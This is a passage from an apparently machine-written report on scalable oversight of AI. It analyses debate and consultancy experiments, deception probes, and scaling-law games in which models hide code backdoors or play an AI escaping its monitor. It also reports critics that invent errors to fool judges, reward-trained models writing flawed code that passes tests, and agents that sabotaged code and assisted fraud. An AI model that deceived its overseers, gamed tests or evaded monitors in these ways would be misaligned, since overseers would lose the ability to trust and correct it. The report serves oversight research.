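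However, the experimenter has already chosen when the model lies and what it lies about. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Because their debaters defended assigned statements, the results show how robust judges are on average, not how they would do on the worst claims an adversary could lead them to. A misleading model could tell the truth except on the questions where its judge was most likely to believe a lie.

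Assigning consultants to lie also makes lies common. If half the consultants are dishonest, a judge has good reason to suspect each one. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 is deliberately wrong, and that the judge classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly. The judge will probably flag the wrong answer, along with about 100 right ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged answers will be deliberately wrong, and an overseer who investigates them all may soon stop taking the flags seriously.

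Methods that detect deliberately induced dishonesty may not detect the kind that training produces by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its output is bad. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, when tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. On the model from Wen and colleagues' own programming experiment, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model whose errors were selected in training is not concealing anything, so it may represent a wrong program internally much as it represents a right one.

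Telling a model to be dishonest is an even weaker substitute for a model with its own aims. The DeepMind researchers instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. At first the solvers obeyed clumsily, and some wrote that they were supposed to be wrong. With training, their accuracy rose to about the same peak as that of normally instructed solvers, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. It shows that rewards can override an instruction, but a model with a lasting aim might earn the same rewards in training and pursue the aim later.

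Rewards from a judge discourage only the lies that the judge catches. In the same experiment, critics that had been told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge kept believing them.

Some evidence of planted errors comes from outside oversight research. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Such case studies show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would or whether a judge would notice. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

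Oversight can also fail without any planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them was scheming. The agents' work would contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, and people might combine even correct findings into an overconfident conclusion. Experimenters can study part of this danger now by training a model against its judge on any task with reference answers, including tasks with long documents. Bowman and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues did not train models this way, so their results show how judges handle errors that training has not selected to fool them.

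## How far results extend to more capable systems

Whether results from experiments on short stories and exam questions extend to more capable systems depends partly on which gap the overseers of those systems will face. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike prefers to frame the problem as supervising agents on hard tasks rather than supervising agents smarter than their supervisors. The two are nearly equivalent, because people want smart agents for hard tasks. But tasks can be hard to check for different reasons, and several of those reasons already apply to the work that AI systems do in 2026.

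### Better oversight for each hour of human time

Long-document tests would be most relevant if real oversight mostly involved effort gaps. Shlegeris argued in July 2024 that it does, because AIs will take more actions than people can investigate. In that case, an oversight method is useful if it makes human judgments more accurate without taking more of people's time. Suppose an unaided reviewer judges 70% of an AI's actions correctly after an hour on each, and 95% after a week on each. A method that raises the one-hour accuracy to 85% is valuable, even though a week of unaided review would still be more accurate.

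In the discussion below the post, understanding an action means knowing enough to judge how good it is. The reviewer doesn't have to know what the best action would have been.

If Shlegeris is right, the experimenter's dilemma also becomes less severe. Shlegeris expects researchers to be able to judge a few actions themselves, slowly and at great expense. The post compares this to developing jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Researchers can write them, but too slowly to get quick feedback on each change to a model. These verdicts could serve as reference answers for testing a less expensive method. Researchers could apply that method to an AI's real work, investigate a random sample thoroughly, and count how often the two verdicts agree.

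Shlegeris would also like to see research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for instance when people audit code for backdoors (hidden malicious behaviour). Such research would trace the curve a(t) for a real task. Most of the story experiments measured only one or two points on such a curve.

More money does not solve every problem of this kind. Hiring more reviewers produces more verdicts but may not speed up each one much. Shlegeris points out that late verdicts hamper online training, in which a model keeps learning from its newest outputs.

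The argument does not cover actions so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole AI project, but Shlegeris expected such actions to be rare with the first models able to transform society. This expectation has held up better for some kinds of work than for others.

### Code that nobody has time to read

Software fits Shlegeris's description well. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, adds that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

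Suppose an engineer spent one hour a day reviewing code in 2024 and now spends eight. With 45 times as much code to review, the engineer has less than a fifth as much time for each line.

The figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define a contribution or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a smaller increase for the second quarter, to eight times the level before coding agents. Anthropic acknowledged that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The volume of code still matters for oversight, since even unnecessary code can contain a security flaw.

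Anthropic also runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Existing checks had missed those bugs, so the reviewer improves oversight without using much more human time.

Reviewing AI-written code mostly involves an effort gap, because a skilled engineer who spent a week on one change could usually understand it. Experiments in which an assistant saves a reviewer time are therefore relevant, but most of them used assistants that nobody had trained against the reviewer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, it learned to write incorrect programs that also passed the tests evaluators wrote. If one version of Claude reviews another version's code, the two may also have the same blind spots.

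### Proofs that a computer checks

AI systems have produced mathematical work that few people could follow in a week. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a major open problem in complexity theory. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

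OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean. A Lean proof spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from fixed rules. People can therefore accept that the conclusion follows before they understand the argument and without trusting the AI that found it. In the theoretical results on debate, a judge can settle a long dispute by checking one step, provided that a debater can find the right one. The kernel checks every step, so nobody has to find the flawed one.

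People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean's definitions sometimes differ from ordinary usage, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A worse mistake is to accidentally give a theorem contradictory conditions. The theorem is then true simply because no object meets them, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

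A statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so checking them takes less time, but it still requires competence. A layperson could study the formal definition of a unique game for a week and still not know whether it was correct, while a complexity theorist might need only an afternoon. Lean therefore leaves a competence gap for most people, but a much smaller one for specialists. An AI trying to mislead specialists would have more success with a subtly wrong statement than with a flawed proof, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the statement.

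In this case, people can reliably accept work that no person had managed to do. This requires a question that someone can state exactly and a checker whose result does not depend on how persuasive an argument is. Most software does not meet the first condition, because nobody has written down exactly what the program should do in every situation.

### Research judgements that no computer can check

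Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though the criteria are hard to specify. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research contains many of them.

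More time does not reliably correct such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, although they had little evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

This resembles a competence gap, but the physicists also lacked an experimental result that nobody had yet. None of the three gaps quite covers this, since in an information gap the AI can see the missing material. A similar problem arises in judging whether a new model will behave safely after release. Neither the judge nor the AI can look up the answer, and waiting to find out could be catastrophic. Debate and decomposition may help people weigh the evidence they have, but they can't supply missing experimental results.

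Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If each paper has a 30% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are worthless is at least 10%. The overall conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if every paper survived careful review.

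According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods don't handle this problem well. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument and has no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain pieces of evidence that overlap. An overseer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, but would then have to trust its selection. A summary might help, as it helped a weak model check translations from invented languages, but it can leave out a rare and important finding.

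AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer used to human work might never check for it.

Experiments on crisp tasks give limited guidance here. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems and puzzles so they could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. They hypothesize that critics would help in the same way on fuzzier work. Decomposition could still be useful if the parts of a fuzzy question are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

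### Measuring how oversight changes with the gap

These cases do not show how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap between judge and AI widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game. A player called Houdini tries to get past the overseer, and a player called the Guard tries to prevent it. Each model receives one rating as Houdini and another as the Guard, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

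p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill at a game to general capability, for which they use ratings from the website Chatbot Arena. Their model has three stages:

1. Below a certain level of capability, a model cannot play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference.
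2. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line with its capability. The slope of the line shows how much each extra point of capability is worth.
3. Eventually the model plays as well as possible and stops improving. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

Language models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Engels and colleagues then tested four games that more closely resemble oversight:

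- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code for it.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

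The last column of the table gives estimates of how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's. These estimates allow for models of intermediate ability overseeing each other in stages, using the number of stages that gives the best chance of success.

| Game | Effect of capability on the Guard | Effect of capability on Houdini | Estimated success |
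|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Large improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Small improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win, so debate's higher baseline may partly explain why it appears to be by far the safest game.

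The slopes are more encouraging, because more capable judges did better on questions that invite popular misconceptions. The pattern was similar for QuALITY stories and logic puzzles, though performance was mostly flat on a set of yes-or-no questions. This is mild evidence that a trend found with long documents can also hold for reasoning tasks. But more capable judges would probably answer more questions correctly without a debate too, so the slopes alone are not enough to determine how much debate contributed.

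In Backdoor Code, Houdini improved faster than the Guard, which Engels and colleagues find concerning. This happened because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models. Once nearly every attempt works, this source of improvement should run out, so extrapolating the trend to stronger models may exaggerate the danger. The results may also understate it, because people often found these backdoors obvious, and a real attacker could spread one across many files.

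The models in these games behaved deceptively because they were instructed to, and planning an escape in a role-playing game is different from carrying one out. The ratings also don't account for time. A Guard with a minute to inspect a program and a Guard with a week would need separate ratings, so the published figures cannot show whether a failure was due to an effort gap or a competence gap. The ratings describe models overseeing other models, but a human overseer's own ability stays roughly the same from one generation of AI to the next, so the gap between the human and the AI grows unless better tools make up for it.

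### Why tests with weak supervisors may be too optimistic

A different approach is to train a strong model on a weaker model's verdicts and test whether it outperforms its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Debate and decomposition are meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts, whereas this approach leaves the errors in and relies on the strong model to learn the intended task despite them.

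Results were relatively good on language tasks but relatively poor for reward models, the part of the experiment closest to ordinary human feedback. With two improvements together, the strong reward model closed between 30% and 40% of the gap. One improvement was stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers could identify only by using the reference answers.

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. Such a model, if trained on human verdicts, may learn to give the verdict a person would give, even when that verdict is wrong. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating weaker models, and doing so may even have been harder for the larger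 ones.

Debates judged by weak models have a similar limitation. Training on billions of human sentences may give a debater far more information about people's blind spots than about GPT-3.5's. A judge model could therefore seem harder to mislead than a person would be.

The second difference is that the strong models' training text probably included many of the tasks, or close equivalents. A superhuman model may acquire its most important abilities in other ways, such as by trial and error in reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspect that these abilities would be harder to draw out. Debates about exam questions have the same problem, because an honest debater can borrow explanations that people have already written for other people. A debater explaining a discovery that only an AI has made would have no such explanations to borrow.

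Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that this second difference does not invalidate the results. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models did significantly better than AlexNet, even though they had never seen the correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether the differences matter in practice by having third-graders supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results are similar.

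AI-generated proofs could provide another check. Researchers could take intermediate claims from a new proof, make some of them false, and ask mathematicians from other fields to judge debates about them. They could establish the reference answers by checking a proof or disproof of each claim in Lean. If the proof was more recent than the debaters' training data, the debaters could not rely on existing human explanations of it.

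### Whether a large enough gap differs in kind

Extrapolation would fail if some gap were too large for present experiments to resemble. Rost (2026) makes a case for this view in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The paper is about whether a superintelligent AI could hold political authority, but much of its argument also applies to judging an AI's work. Rost argues that theories of government assume cognitive comparability, a rough parity in how governors and governed can think.

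Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools or the access to see it, which better tools could fix. It is incomprehensible if people could see all of it and still not follow it. By contrast, a diligent enough reader could understand even a difficult 200-page opinion by a judge. In this report's terms, opacity resembles an information gap, incomprehensibility is a competence gap that no amount of study would close, and the judge's opinion presents an effort gap. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be normal with a superintelligent AI, because its advantage would come from kinds of thinking that people cannot do.

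Such a gap could also make several safeguards fail at once. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. Rost argues that with a radically more capable AI, these checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI's performance. Similarly, an overseer who used debate, written critiques and summaries would be less protected than they seemed if all three relied on the same human ability to recognise a good argument.

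Machine-checked proofs are a counterexample to part of this argument. Finding a proof may require kinds of thinking that only an AI can do, but checking it does not. People can also judge a system by its results without following its reasoning. Rost accepts this for moderate gaps but points out that people would need an independent way to assess the results, and that a much more capable AI might influence the measures they used.

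Rost calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is almost true by definition that the checks fail across a radical gap. Rost does not specify how large a gap must be for this to happen, which is still unknown and may differ for proofs, code and safety assessments. Although a radical gap is a difference in kind, it could develop gradually, with no single new model that is obviously beyond oversight.

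### Using each generation to oversee the next

If nobody can oversee a system much more capable than they are, perhaps a series of overseers can do it in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people first confirm that an initial agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them assess Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, the earlier agent will be able to do the research needed to align it.

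Montoro reports that Claude already helps with experiments, training data, automated evaluations and safety audits as Anthropic develops its next models. The company calls this "closing the loop", and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as the company's core business plan.

The model from Engels and colleagues can show when small steps would help. Suppose that each extra point of general capability adds one point to a player's rating in the game, whichever role it plays. Suppose also that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, so that it wins 97% of the time. The task is to oversee a system 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard:

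- In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time.
- In five steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time. The chance that all five win is 0.91⁵, or about 62%.

Suppose instead that the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Oversight then succeeds 0.3% of the time with a single step and 0.08% with five. Dividing the gap into steps helps only if overseers have a clear advantage over systems of about their own ability. People have a large advantage of this kind when they check proofs with Lean. It is much less clear that anyone has one when judging whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe.

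Even 62% would be far too low if a failure could be catastrophic, and the risk recurs with each new generation of systems. If every generation has a 5% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after 14 generations.

The calculation assumes the steps are independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If the same strengths and weaknesses decided every step, all five would usually succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be closer to 91%. But later agents would then be unlikely to correct an earlier mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make more correlated errors than people do, because the agents share training data, training methods and sometimes weights.

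*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem. People would rely on one AI to establish that another is safe, but they first need grounds for trusting the AI they rely on. As a precaution, the post suggests getting both an unaided human judgement and an AI-assisted one, and releasing a system only if it is judged safe both ways. This would help if an assistant talked people out of a valid objection. It would help less across a competence gap, where unaided judges might not notice the problem.

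The gap between people and the newest agent can grow large even if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last. Cotra hoped that methods that work slightly below the level of the best humans would also work slightly above it. In the five-step example, people who started level with the first Guard would end up 1,000 points behind. They would have to trust the fourth agent's assessment of the fifth or check it themselves. For a mathematical proof, they could still use Lean. For code, they could investigate a sample of changes, though this would probably take more effort with each generation. For a fuzzy judgement about safety, they might have little evidence beyond the previous agent's assessment.

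Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could show how much people still contribute. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. If developers repeated this for every generation of agents, with and without the human reviewers, they could see when the reviewers stopped finding errors the agents missed. The exercise would cover only errors the first team knew how to ask for, and reviewers might do worse on errors nobody had thought of.
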